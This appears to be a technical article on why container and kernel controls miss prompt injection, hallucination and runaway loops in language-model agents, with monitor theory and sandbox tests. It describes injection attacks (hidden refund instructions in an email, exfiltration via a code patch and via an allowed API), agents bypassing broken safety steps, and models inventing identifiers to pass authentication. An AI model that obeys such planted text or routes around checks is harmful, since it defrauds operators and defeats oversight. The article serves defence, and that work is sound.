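# Detecting and containing prompt injection, hallucination and runaway agents where container and kernel security falls short

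## What container and kernel security covers, and three failures it does not recognise

Organisations commonly run language-model software as they run other server software, in containers on Linux, often under Kubernetes, the open-source system that starts containers, spreads them across machines and restarts them when they crash. A container is a group of processes that shares the host machine's kernel but gets only a restricted view of the machine. The kernel is the core of the operating system, through which every program reaches files and networks. Engineers have spent about two decades tightening that restricted view to keep one program from interfering with another or with the host, and it works well for that purpose.

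A language model can fail without attempting anything its container forbids. It may follow an instruction that a stranger hid in a document (prompt injection), state something false as fact (hallucination), or repeat a failing action hundreds of times (runaway behaviour). The container stays intact and the dashboards show nothing wrong. Container security misses these failures because of what each control takes as its input.

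### What each platform control decides

Platform controls are the security that the infrastructure enforces on a workload, whatever the workload is for. Operators normally stack several of them.

Linux namespaces limit what a process can see by giving it a private process list, file tree and set of network interfaces, so it cannot even name a process in another container. Control groups limit how much memory and processor time a container can use. If a container exceeds its memory limit, the kernel kills a process inside it, and if it exceeds its processor share, the kernel makes it wait.

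Programs request kernel services through system calls, and seccomp runs a small filter before each call. The filter checks the call's number and raw arguments, then allows the call, makes it fail with an error, or kills the process. An operator can use it to stop a web service from loading kernel modules. But the filter cannot follow a pointer into memory, so it can block opening files altogether but cannot allow or block particular file names.

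File access rules close that gap. SELinux labels every process and file, and the kernel checks each access against an administrator's policy, whichever user the process runs as. With Landlock, a program restricts itself and its child processes to listed directories and cannot later undo the restriction. In *Every layer counts* (Red Hat, 2026), Adel Zaalouk describes a manipulated agent that tries to print a private SSH key. Under a Landlock rule, the kernel returns an access error, and not even the root user can loosen the rule.

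These protections all depend on the kernel that the containers share, and a bug in that kernel can defeat them. A microVM is a lightweight virtual machine that gives a workload its own kernel. An attacker who breaks out of a container inside a microVM must still escape that disposable virtual machine to reach the host.

Egress control limits which outside addresses a workload may contact. Standard Kubernetes network policies match IP addresses, which Red Hat considers a poor fit for agents because agents call online services whose addresses change often. Red Hat's OpenShift platform can filter by domain name instead. OpenShell, an open-source sandbox that Red Hat plans to add to its platform, can apply different rules to programs in the same container. It identifies the program behind each request by its SHA-256 hash, so the agent's own runtime can reach GitHub while a download tool cannot.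 Workload identity lets the receiving service verify which workload is calling. Under SPIFFE, a workload identity framework, each workload holds its own cryptographic identity instead of a shared API key.

Zaalouk warns that default settings fall well short of this. Default security profiles often let an agent run arbitrary programs, and Kubernetes pods (the units in which it runs containers) automatically mount a token for the cluster's interface, which most agents never need. Red Hat sells the hardened alternative, but an administrator can check both claims in a configuration file.

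Each of these decisions depends on a mechanical fact: a system call number, a path, an address, a quantity or a certificate. None depends on the content of a sentence or the reason for an action. The semantic gap is the difference between what a system event records, such as a file write, and what the action means for the task.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes text and produces more text. An agent is a language model run in a loop that chooses actions, receives their results and chooses again. The ordinary software around the model, called the harness, does the running:

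1. The harness builds a prompt from the operator's standing instructions, the descriptions of the available tools, the task, and whatever has happened so far.
2. The model returns text. That text may contain a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something: the name of a tool and the arguments to give it.
3. The harness carries out the call with its own credentials and collects the result.
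4. The harness adds the call and the result to the history and builds the next prompt from the longer history. The loop ends when the model returns an answer with no tool call in it, or when the harness reaches a limit, if it has one.

The harness carries out every call, so the kernel attributes every action to the harness. Whether the shop's policy requires a refund or a fraudster manipulated the model into issuing it, the same program opens the same kind of connection, so the kernel can't tell the two apart.

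The prompt is also a single stream of text. Markers can label one part as the operator's instructions and another as a customer's email, but no equivalent of a file permission forces the model to treat the email as data only. Snyk, a security company, says agents choose tools, chain them and pass data between steps "without strong guarantees about intent or safety".

### A support agent that fails in three ways

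For example, an online shop might run a customer-support agent with four tools, which read incoming emails, look up orders, issue refunds and send replies. The shop's written policy allows refunds on unworn goods within 30 days.

The shop has secured its platform carefully. The container runs without root privileges on a read-only file system, inside its own microVM, and a seccomp filter and an SELinux policy restrict what it can do. Egress rules permit traffic only to the mail server, the order database, the payment provider and the service that hosts the model. The payment provider verifies the agent's workload identity before it accepts a refund request. However, the harness does not limit the number of turns the agent can take.

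Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not authorise. It is indirect when the text arrives in content that the model reads as part of its work. For example, a customer emails about a late parcel. Below the signature, in white text on a white background, the email adds that a supervisor has approved a full refund on last year's order and that the assistant should issue it at once. The agent looks up the order, issues the refund and sends a confirmation. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents* (2026) describes the same kind of attack on a finance agent through a tool's description, which the harness puts into the prompt and few people ever read. Malware scanners offer little help because the payload is prose. Zaalouk reports that a VirusTotal scan of a marketplace for agent add-ons found 314 malicious ones from a single publisher, all disguised as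 legitimate tools, with plain-language instructions as their payload.

A second customer asks whether she can return shoes she bought seven weeks ago. The agent replies that the shop accepts returns within 90 days. No such policy exists, and no attacker was involved. Hallucination is model output that is false, or unsupported by the given sources, but presented as fact. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, uses a slightly narrower definition: output that appears plausible but contains fabricated or inaccurate information. If the agent promises a refund within five days and happens to be right, although no document it was reading mentions five days, that counts as a hallucination only under the wider definition. Air Canada's chatbot similarly misinformed a traveller, who then won a legal case against the airline. The example appears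 in *LLM09:2025 誤情報 (Misinformation)*, coky-t's Japanese translation from an English risk catalogue.

Runaway behaviour means that an agent continues, repeats or widens its actions beyond what the task called for, with or without an attacker. For example, the agent tries to issue a refund owed to a third customer, but the payment provider returns an error, and the agent keeps retrying all night with the same result. In a worse case, the payment goes through but the confirmation is lost, so each retry pays the customer again.

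Even the harmless variant costs money, and the cost grows faster than the number of retries. Unimon's *What Is a Token Trap?* explains that agents include earlier steps and tool results in each new prompt, so every attempt makes the next one longer. If the opening prompt has 2,000 tokens (the word fragments by which model providers bill) and each failed attempt adds 300, then n attempts consume 2,000n + 150n(n − 1) input tokens. Ten attempts use 33,500 tokens, and a thousand use about 152 million, some 4,500 times as many. Harnesses that shorten the history and providers that charge less for repeated text reduce the cost somewhat.

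Here is roughly what the platform would record in each case, next to a refund that went as it should.

| Platform record | Correct refund | Email with hidden instructions | Invented policy | Endless retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processes and system calls | The harness, usual calls | Same | Same | Same, many times over |
| File access | Permitted paths only | Same | Same | Same |
| Network connections | Model, orders, payments, mail | Same four | Model and mail | Model and payments, alternating |
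| Workload identity | Valid | Valid | Valid | Valid every time |
| Processor and memory | Low | Low | Low | Low; memory rises slowly |
| Security alerts | None | None | None | None, unless someone set an alarm on call counts |

To container and kernel monitoring, the injected refund looks identical to a correct one, and the invented policy looks like any email exchange in which no refund was due. Only the endless retry produces a visible signal, and it is faint. The retries increase the number of connections, but so do genuine refunds on a busy day, and processor use stays low because agents spend much of their time waiting for a remote model. PolicyLayer's *Runaway Tool Loops* claims that such loops often run for days because each call looks normal and the cost climbs gradually, and that they usually end only when the monthly invoice arrives. PolicyLayer sells controls on tool calls and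 gives no counts to support the claim, but the mechanism it describes is sound.

### Detecting, enforcing and containing

Three different jobs tend to share the label "guardrail", and products often mix them.

A detector estimates whether an input, output or action is bad. For the support agent, it might be a classifier that reads each incoming email and returns the probability that the email contains commands. A detector can miss bad cases and flag harmless ones. Attackers can also revise an attack in response to a particular defence, which is called an adaptive attack. A detector that does well on a fixed set of test attacks may do much worse against adaptive ones.

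A policy engine is software outside the model that allows, refuses or defers actions according to fixed rules. The shop could use one that refuses refunds on orders more than 30 days old and sends any refund above €50 to a member of staff. It would have stopped the refund on last year's order without having to judge the email. It would also have allowed a hidden request for a €40 refund on a recent order, because that request breaks neither rule. The engine can only enforce the rules it has, and those rules can only use facts that the engine receives.

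Containment limits the damage from a failure that nobody prevented. For example, a €500 daily cap on total refunds would limit losses, and a ten-minute delay on outgoing replies would give staff time to recall them. Neither measure requires anyone to know which refund or reply was bad.

Combining these jobs has consequences that are easy to overlook. If the shop connects its email classifier to an automatic block, each false alarm leaves a customer without an answer. Platform controls handle enforcement and containment. They apply fixed rules very reliably, but to facts far below the level at which the three failures occur.

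### Where the failures stand in the OWASP lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation whose ranked lists of risks security teams use as checklists. OWASP (2026) released the current *Top 10 for LLM Applications* in August 2026, and OWASP (2025) released the current *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The table takes its labels for the newer LLM list from Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, for the older LLM numbering from OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, and for the agentic list from *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025).

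| Failure | LLM list, 2026 | Number in 2025 | Agentic list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | LLM01 Prompt Injection | LLM01 | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack |
| Hallucination | LLM07 Misinformation | LLM09 | No entry of its own; nearest are ASI08 Cascading Failures and ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation |
| Runaway behaviour | LLM03 Excessive Agency, LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | LLM06, LLM10 | ASI02 Tool Misuse, ASI10 Rogue Agents |

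The renumbering is a trap for anyone who reads older guidance: LLM06 meant excessive agency in 2025 and means unbounded consumption now.

Some of the new list's categories match the three failures only loosely. By the list's definitions, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, misinformation is broader than hallucination, since it also covers output that goes wrong because of ambiguous prompts or biased data. Unbounded consumption centres on what attackers gain from uncontrolled use, but the support agent retried all night without an attacker. Excessive agency describes the condition that makes a runaway possible (too much functionality, too many permissions or too much autonomy) more than the runaway itself. For agentic systems, Galileo's *OWASP ASI02* draws on a companion catalogue of threats to place loops and runaway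 use of paid services under tool misuse.

DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes the new list as three rings, with prompt injection in the outer ring of entry points, excessive agency in a middle ring of amplifiers, and misinformation and over-consumption in the core, as impacts. This arrangement describes an attack working its way inwards well, but it fits the shop's second and third customers less well, because in their cases the impact appeared without an entry point.

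Expert votes carry three quarters of the weight in the ranking, and an automated analysis of 7,714 recorded incidents carries the rest, according to DCOD. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to stop injection, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the table of platform records suggests another reason, which is that a company whose logs show an ordinary refund has no incident to report. The incident counts cannot separate the two explanations. The incident record was a main cause of misinformation's rise from ninth place to seventh, perhaps because customers who receive a false answer tend to find out.

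### The CNCF threat model

In March 2026 the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which maintains Kubernetes, published an article that applies this reasoning to an ordinary set-up. An operator runs Ollama, a local language model server, in a pod and puts a chat interface in front of it. The result is a programmable system that takes untrusted input and sits in front of internal services, tools and possibly credentials. Kubernetes schedules and isolates this system correctly. The pods are running, the logs are clean and resource use is stable, but Kubernetes cannot determine whether a prompt should be allowed, whether a response leaks sensitive data, or whether the model should have access to a given tool.

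The article works through four risks from the 2025 list. Prompt injection comes first, and it asks the question that operators already ask about any interface: does untrusted input get to control the program? An ordinary interface can check its input against a schema, but natural language has none. Sensitive information disclosure gets a vivid example, a user who requests a sample configuration file and receives one with plausible-looking secret keys in it. Supply chain risk concerns models from public hubs, whose contents nobody can read the way one reads source code. For excessive agency the article appeals to least privilege, the principle by which Kubernetes components do not get administrator rights by default. Its remedy is a policy layer between users and model, similar to the gateways that companies already put in front of their programming interfaces but able to inspect prompts,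 responses and tool calls. (It also credits managed AI services with handling these controls for their customers, although no provider knows a shop's refund rules unless the shop supplies them.)

The article's diagnosis holds up, with two reservations. It names misinformation and unbounded consumption as entries in the OWASP list but doesn't pursue them, so it offers little on hallucination or loops. Its remark about tools also goes slightly too far, because an egress rule or a workload identity can keep a model from reaching the payment provider at all. Neither can distinguish between refunds, however, once the provider is on the permitted list. The article is a collaboration with two vendors, Cloudsmith and MetalBear, though it mostly recommends other companies' gateways. InfoQ's *CNCF Warns Kubernetes Alone Is Not Enough to Secure LLM Workloads* condenses the argument to "operational health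 does not equal security" and adds, fairly, that access rules, network policies and container isolation remain necessary.

### Effects that platform controls can still block

Platform controls do not recognise prompt injection, hallucination or runaway behaviour, but they can block some of the effects. If the hidden text in the customer's email had instructed the agent to read a private key rather than issue a refund, a Landlock rule would have blocked the read. If it had instructed the agent to send the order database to an unfamiliar server, egress control would have blocked the connection. If it had led the agent to run code that exploits a kernel bug, the microVM would have contained the attacker. The platform would not have recorded the injection in any of these cases. It would have logged a denied read or connection, which an alert operator might have traced back to the injection.

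Container and kernel security can block harm that requires access outside the agent's job, but it doesn't recognise harm done through access the job requires. The support agent never needs an SSH key, so denying it one doesn't affect its work. It does need to issue refunds and send emails, so harmful refunds and emails look like normal work. Security writers describe this problem in different ways. Snyk says tool misuse arises even when an agent stays entirely within its permissions. Aviatrix's *Living off the Agent* observes that an attacker who steers an agent brings no program of their own and acts under an approved identity, which defeats controls that look for foreign code. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* notes that a system can be "working as designed" while it takes steps that a human would be unlikely to approve.

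Much current guidance therefore assumes that the model will fail. OWASP advises designers to expect that someone will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to restrict in advance what the model may do and what its outputs may reach. Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, calls this "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" in the OWASP (2026) announcement. Zaalouk goes further and tells platform teams to treat the agent's compromise as certain. These are the views of practitioners, several of whom sell the controls in question, and they do not measure how much damage any given control prevents.

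Platform controls protect unevenly against the three failures. They prevent the most dramatic outcomes of injection but not the refund. They can help with the endless retry if the operator adds a request quota, a platform-level measure that a standard container does not set. They cannot detect or stop the invented 90-day policy, because its only effect is an email to a customer through the shop's own mail server.

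## Theory: what a runtime monitor can and cannot decide

A runtime monitor observes a program as it runs and decides at each step whether the program may continue. Seccomp filters, egress rules, policy engines and email classifiers are all runtime monitors. They differ in the information they receive and the actions they can take, and both factors set limits that better engineering cannot remove. Much of the theory dates from between 1972 and 2000, well before language-model agents existed.

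### The same system calls for two purposes

The semantic gap arises because a monitor's verdict depends only on the information that reaches it. If an authorised run and an unauthorised run give the monitor the same information, it must treat them alike, so it either blocks the authorised run or permits the unauthorised one. Random verdicts don't help, because the monitor would then block both runs with the same probability.

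The shop's correct refund and its injected one are such a pair, since both leave the same entries in the platform's records.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for reviewers who vet agent add-ons before installation. Its example is a mail skill, a package whose code always calls the same function to send an email, while written instructions tell the model how to compose the body. A benign version prescribes a fixed template, and a malicious version tells the model to copy a password into the email. Because the code and interface are identical, a reviewer who examines only those must reach the same verdict on both, and a reviewer who must never approve a leaking skill has to keep the checks on both. The written instructions offer more evidence, but the attacker wrote them. The paper concludes that the missing evidence, namely the exact arguments, the resources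 already read and the user's authenticated request, is first available together immediately before a tool call.

A monitor can also gain information by keeping a record of earlier actions. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uploads a harmless status report to GitHub, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and then runs the identical upload command. A filter that checks each command separately must treat the two uploads alike. Tether runs each command in a disposable layer of the file system, traces its system calls, holds its network requests at a proxy and keeps a sensitivity label on every file. It permits the first upload, but the copy changes the report's label from public to sensitive, so Tether refuses the second.

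This memory is approximate because a program's exact data flow cannot, in general, be reconstructed from its system calls. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether therefore gives the second file the first's label, even if the script copied nothing. This causes some false alarms but avoids missing the flows it tracks. Sistla and colleagues exclude "purely semantic attacks" that break no rule about data flow. The shop's injected refund is one such attack, since it doesn't send a confidential file anywhere.

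### Where AARM places the monitor

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), an open specification from February 2026, sets out what a system must do to check an agent's actions before they take effect. Its rules account for the semantic gap. The system must always refuse some actions, such as deleting the production database, but other decisions depend on the session. Even if an agent is allowed to query customer records and email partners, an email to a partner straight after a query for personal data could be a leak. Deleting records looks dangerous unless the user asked the agent to clear out test data. If an agent starts changing credentials outside the usual maintenance window and the context doesn't make clear why, the system should defer the action until it has more information.

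Errico compares four places to put the monitor. The kernel option uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small verified programs in the kernel to observe or restrict what processes do.

| Position | What the deployer must control | Resistance to bypass | View of an action's meaning | Session context | Meets AARM alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway between agent and tools | Network | High | High | Limited | Yes |
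| Library inside the harness | Code | Medium | Very high | Full | Yes |
| Kernel, through eBPF | Host | Very high | Low | None | No |
| Hook in a vendor's hosted agent | Policy only | Depends on vendor | Depends on vendor | Depends on vendor | If the hooks suffice |

A monitor in the kernel is the hardest to evade but has the least information about what an action means. Errico therefore says that kernel-level monitoring alone cannot make the context-dependent decisions, and that vendors must not claim conformance based on it alone. He recommends it as a backstop that can block known bad addresses and sensitive paths even if an agent gets around the main monitor.

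System calls do provide some session context, so "none" is too strong. Tether refuses the second upload based on the session's history, most of which it gets from system calls. But system calls don't include the user's request, so a monitor that sees only them can't judge whether an action serves that request. Some tools try to supply the request by joining kernel events to the prompts behind them. The argument above doesn't apply to these tools because they use additional information.

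Errico also classes the harness as untrusted, yet his specification allows a library running inside it to qualify on its own. He acknowledges that malicious code or a misconfiguration could let tool calls bypass the library. The more ambitious part of AARM scores how far an action has drifted from the original request by comparing numerical representations of text, so it is a detector with an error rate. A support agent handles refunds every day, for example, so a refund requested by an injected prompt could easily score as close to the original request.

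### Valid credentials and the confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) is the classic account of misused authority. Its "nearly true story" is about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had a licence to write files in its own directory, where it recorded usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's licence, found it valid, and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

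Hardy argues that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody granted the licence. The compiler had authority from two sources, its licence and the user who ran it, but could not specify which one it was using for a given file. His remedy is a capability, a reference that identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a request to write to the billing file would fail because the user had no capability for it.

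The support agent is a deputy of this kind. The shop gives it authority over refunds, but customers, who have no such authority, supply much of the text it acts on. Even when the hidden instruction succeeds, the payment provider correctly verifies the agent's identity. In Errico's database example, an agent with write access deletes a damaged table because an error message recommends it. The credentials are valid in both cases, so stricter credential checks would not prevent either action.

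An agent is harder to fix than the compiler. The compiler kept its two file names separate, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A model's prompt has no such separation, so the harness has to provide it. For each email, ordinary code could look up the relevant order and give the agent a capability for that order alone. The hidden request for last year's refund would then fail, but a hidden request to refund the late parcel would still succeed, because the capability limits the agent to one order without checking whether the refund is due.

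Later theory explains why a complete repair is so difficult. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk formally define what it means for a program to be free of such attacks. They relate this to information-flow integrity, which roughly means that untrusted input does not influence protected actions. A support agent that fully met this condition would be useless, because customers' emails are untrusted input and could not influence refunds.

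### Three requirements for a reference monitor

The standard test of an enforcement mechanism comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, which checks every access by any program to data, devices or other programs against a list of authorised accesses. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, because otherwise a malicious user could change it. The system must always invoke it, and any program exempt from its checks becomes part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standard. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, or nobody can know that it works. Anderson's panel applied these requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, and found that it suspended its own memory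 checks while doing work for users and contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

The requirement that the monitor always run is especially hard to meet with agents, because they look for another route when one fails. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately broke protective steps, such as the scan that should precede a file upload, and observed what seven models did next. In 41 of 249 runs that ended normally after such a fault, the agent performed the sensitive operation without the protection. Random faults led to the same outcome in 9 of 247 runs. Of those 50 runs, 39 still completed the requested task, so a check for task completion alone would have passed them. A check inside one upload tool does nothing if the agent can use another, so Ma and colleagues place the check at the sensitive operation itself, whichever tool the agent uses to reach it.

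Tampering is a realistic worry wherever the agent can run commands. If the agent can write to the directory that holds the policy file, an injected instruction can cause it to edit the file. Platform controls such as file access rules and separate containers can keep the agent from reaching the policy engine.

A policy engine with a dozen refund rules can be small enough to test fully. A second language model that reviews the first cannot, because nobody can test its responses to every possible text. It may also read the same hostile email as the first model. Even a small engine depends on correct input. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, reports that models sometimes hallucinate user identifiers to get past authentication checks. An engine that takes the customer number from the model's tool call will apply its rules even if the model invented that number. The harness should take the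 number from the login session instead.

A reference monitor that met all three requirements would still permit a €40 refund triggered by prompt injection, because the support agent issues it and the list of authorised accesses allows that agent to issue refunds.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting a run

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider concluded that if a monitor knows only what a program has done so far and can only stop it, every policy the monitor can enforce is a safety property. A safety property requires that some identifiable bad thing never happens.

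Let σ be a run and σ[..i] its first i steps. A policy, defined as a set P of acceptable runs, is a safety property if for every run σ outside P there is some i such that no continuation of σ[..i] belongs to P. Every unacceptable run therefore passes a point after which nothing can make it acceptable, and the monitor has to halt the run before that point. A monitor can reject a run only after finitely many steps, and it cannot permit a violation on the chance that later steps will correct it, because the program might stop first.

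Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". The first read moves it to the second state, where it halts the program at any attempt to send. Schneider notes that the monitor enforces the intended rule only if it recognises every way of reading a file and every way of sending a message, including obscure ones.

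*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the result to agents whose tool calls cannot be undone. A gate that decides before each call, and never interferes with a compliant run, can enforce only safety properties whose state it can track. One of Ray's examples is a daily cap on transfers to any one recipient, which needs only a running total per recipient and a trusted clock. The theory sorts the shop's rules as follows.

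| Rule for the support agent | Enforceable by a gate? | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| No email to an unlisted recipient | Yes | The recipient field and the list |
| No more than €500 in refunds a day | Yes | A running total and a trusted clock |
| No refund on an old order without a supervisor's approval | Yes | An approval record that customers cannot write to |
| Every statement in a reply is true | Not from the run alone | A reference for each fact and a way to compare |
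| Every refund owed eventually reaches the customer | No | A substitute, such as an alert to staff after a failed payment |
| The task finishes | No | A substitute, such as a limit on steps |

The recipient rule holds regardless of an injection's wording, because the gate doesn't process the text. It still allows an injected reply to the attacker's own address if the attacker is a customer and therefore on the list of allowed recipients.

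Hallucination poses a different difficulty. "Never send a false statement" has the form of a safety property, since the violation happens at a definite moment, when the email is sent, but the gate cannot determine from the run alone whether a statement is false. To detect that the invented 90-day return policy is false, it needs a document held by the shop. Checking whether the sources in the prompt support a reply is somewhat easier because the harness holds both texts, though comparing them still requires judgement. Ray makes the same distinction for a ban on emailing personal data to outsiders: a lookup settles who is an outsider, but only a fallible judge can decide whether free text contains personal data. The shop could avoid the problem with a cruder rule that blocks any reply about returns giving a number of days other than 30. This would have caught the error, but it would also block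 a truthful reply that a parcel has been in transit for six days.

A runtime monitor cannot establish that an agent will retry forever, because however long the agent has been running, it might finish at the next step. A monitor can enforce a limit of 20 turns with a counter, but that rule is stricter than the one the shop wants, because it also stops some slow tasks that would have succeeded. Schneider notes that a stricter policy always satisfies the original safety property, even if it forbids every run. A monitor's blocked-attack rate therefore means little without a figure for how much legitimate work it blocks.

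The lost payment confirmation shows the same trade-off on a small scale. The gate can enforce "never pay the same order twice" by counting payment requests. But if the first request failed, the gate also blocks the retry that the customer is owed.

Schneider shows that no monitor of this kind can guarantee that a user waits no more than a set number of seconds, because time keeps passing after the monitor halts the program. A monitor can enforce a limit on execution steps, but if it does so by stopping the program, the user gets no result. For the shop, a monitor can enforce "the agent takes no action after ten minutes" but not "the customer has an answer within ten minutes".

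More powerful monitors can enforce more rules. Ray's example is the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. A gate that must allow or refuse each payment immediately cannot enforce this rule, but a monitor that can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives can. The ten-minute delay on the shop's outgoing replies works similarly, by postponing the moment an action becomes irreversible.

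### Why most alarms can be false

Errors are unavoidable where a rule depends on a judgement, so the useful question is how many occur. Ray applies the standard statistical result that, for a given body of information, each rate of misses has a lowest possible rate of false blocks. No combination of detectors using the same information can go below that minimum, but detectors with better information can.

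When attacks are rare, most of even a good detector's alarms can be false. Suppose the shop and others like it process 1,000,000 emails, of which 100 contain an attack, and a classifier detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless emails. It catches 95 attacks and wrongly flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless emails, so only 1.9% of its roughly 5,095 alarms are real.

In general, if p is the share of inputs that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). Raising detection to 100% in the example lifts the share only to 2.0%. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, one harmless email in 10,500. The frequency of attacks matters just as much:

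| Attacks per million emails | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 950 | about 5,000 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | about 4,950 | 66% |

A detector can still be useful when only a low share of its alarms are real attacks. If staff need two minutes per alarm, checking the alarms in the first row takes about 170 hours. If the classifier blocks emails automatically, it rejects 53 harmless emails for every attack it stops. At €5 per unanswered email, those rejections cost the shop €265, which is worthwhile if the attack would have cost €500 but not if it would have led to a €40 refund.

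A deployer cannot tell from theory which row applies to them. The attack frequencies and error rates here are assumptions. Researchers have measured error rates for real detectors, but the results vary widely. Schneider's and Ray's theorems are likewise limited, because they bound what a monitor can do with its information and powers but do not establish how often attackers, customers or faulty services produce a case beyond those bounds.

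Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an attack gets past the detector. With a 95% detection rate, a given attack has a 5% chance of passing. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and with 90 attempts it rises to 99%. Even with a 99% detection rate, the chance over 20 attempts is 18%.

The attempts may not be independent, so the true probability could be lower or higher than 64%. If a classifier always returns the same verdict on the same text, resending a rejected email unchanged gains the attacker nothing. An attacker who learns from each rejection can do better than 64%. Even without an attacker, an agent may react to a refusal by trying another route. Ray shows that when blocking changes what the agent proposes next, scores from a fixed test set may not determine how the gate performs in use. The calculation also assumes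 that failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker. If the shop suspends a customer's account at the first detected attack, the attacker has only one chance with that account, and the probability falls back to 5% until they open another.

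## Experiments with operating-system tracing and sandbox policies

An operating-system sandbox policy restricts the files, programs and network addresses an agent can use, regardless of the model's output. A tracing tool records the agent's actions and is meant to link each one to the prompt that led to it, which narrows the semantic gap between prompts and system activity. Researchers and vendors have tested both since 2025, mostly in small experiments on coding agents, and have usually tested their own products.

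### One agent under three protections

In July 2026 Eitan Geiger of Red Hat published *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes*, a test of one coding agent in three Kubernetes pods. The pods used the same container image, agent software (OpenCode) and model (Gemma4-31b), and differed only in their protection. The first pod ran in a microVM with no filter on outgoing traffic. The second ran in an ordinary container inside NVIDIA's OpenShell. The third ran OpenShell inside a microVM.

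OpenShell sends every outgoing connection through a proxy. The proxy checks the destination, the port and the program making the connection, and it can check the type of web request and its path (Red Hat, 2026). It blocks any connection the policy does not list, and Geiger's policy listed only the model server. OpenShell also limits file access through Landlock, filters system calls and runs the agent as an unprivileged user. NVIDIA's overview describes a further control on which model providers may receive the agent's prompts.

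The first threat was data theft through prompt injection. Geiger wrote a harmless code patch whose description told the agent to send its environment variables, which include API keys, to a simulated attacker's server. The second threat was a working exploit for a Linux kernel flaw called Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). The flaw lets an ordinary process alter the kernel's in-memory copy of a file it may only read. Containers started from the same image share these copies, so one container can change what another reads. To check whether the damage had spread, Geiger started a fresh container from the same image on the same machine and read a marker file there.

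| Protection | Data theft | Kernel exploit |
|---|---|---|
| MicroVM only | Attacker's server received the environment variables | Marker file unchanged |
| OpenShell only | Proxy refused the connection | Marker file altered, in the fresh container too |
| Both | Proxy refused the connection | Marker file unchanged |

The microVM let the data out because it forwards network traffic without inspecting it. OpenShell could not stop the exploit because its file rules and system-call filter rely on the kernel that the exploit attacks. Its proxy runs on that kernel too, so Geiger warns that a more targeted exploit might alter the proxy. That would violate Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof. The exploit failed inside the microVM because the container's files arrive through a file-sharing system that does not expose the host's cached copies.

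Red Hat has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the platform and now ships OpenShell with OpenShift AI 3.5 as a Developer Preview. Geiger published his scripts, so others can repeat the test. A more serious limit is that he tried only two attacks, one suited to each layer. The result shows that each layer has a gap, but not how often either gap matters. The first pod also had no egress rules, and an ordinary Kubernetes network policy could have blocked the attacker's server. The test therefore supports adding egress control to a microVM, but not choosing OpenShell over other ways of doing so.

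Geiger also left the model out and ran the data-sending command himself, instead of letting the agent read the patch. He calls this the stricter test because the sandbox gets no help from a model that refuses. That is true of the proxy, but the test doesn't measure how often the injection succeeds or what an agent tries after a refusal.

Still, it is reasonable to assume that the model will comply with a malicious prompt. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting such a prompt into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The instructions came from the user, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only egress controls and file restrictions would have prevented this.

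The kernel result depends on how well the operator maintains the shared kernel. Geiger argues that a system-call filter is not a solution to Copy Fail, because blocking the kernel interface that the exploit uses would break encryption software. Docker (2026), by contrast, has blocked that interface in its default profiles since Docker Engine 29.4.3, and says that hosts with that version or a patched kernel are not exposed. The second attack would therefore have failed against an up-to-date shared kernel. A microVM is more valuable against unreported flaws, and Copy Fail was in Linux for nine years before anyone found it.

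Geiger also reports no results for legitimate work. An agent that can reach only its model server cannot download a software package, so most teams would need to permit more addresses.

### When data leaves through a permitted address

Data could leak through any address on a sandbox's list of permitted destinations. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine whose proxy permits traffic to Anthropic's API, because the product cannot work without it. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the API was on its list.

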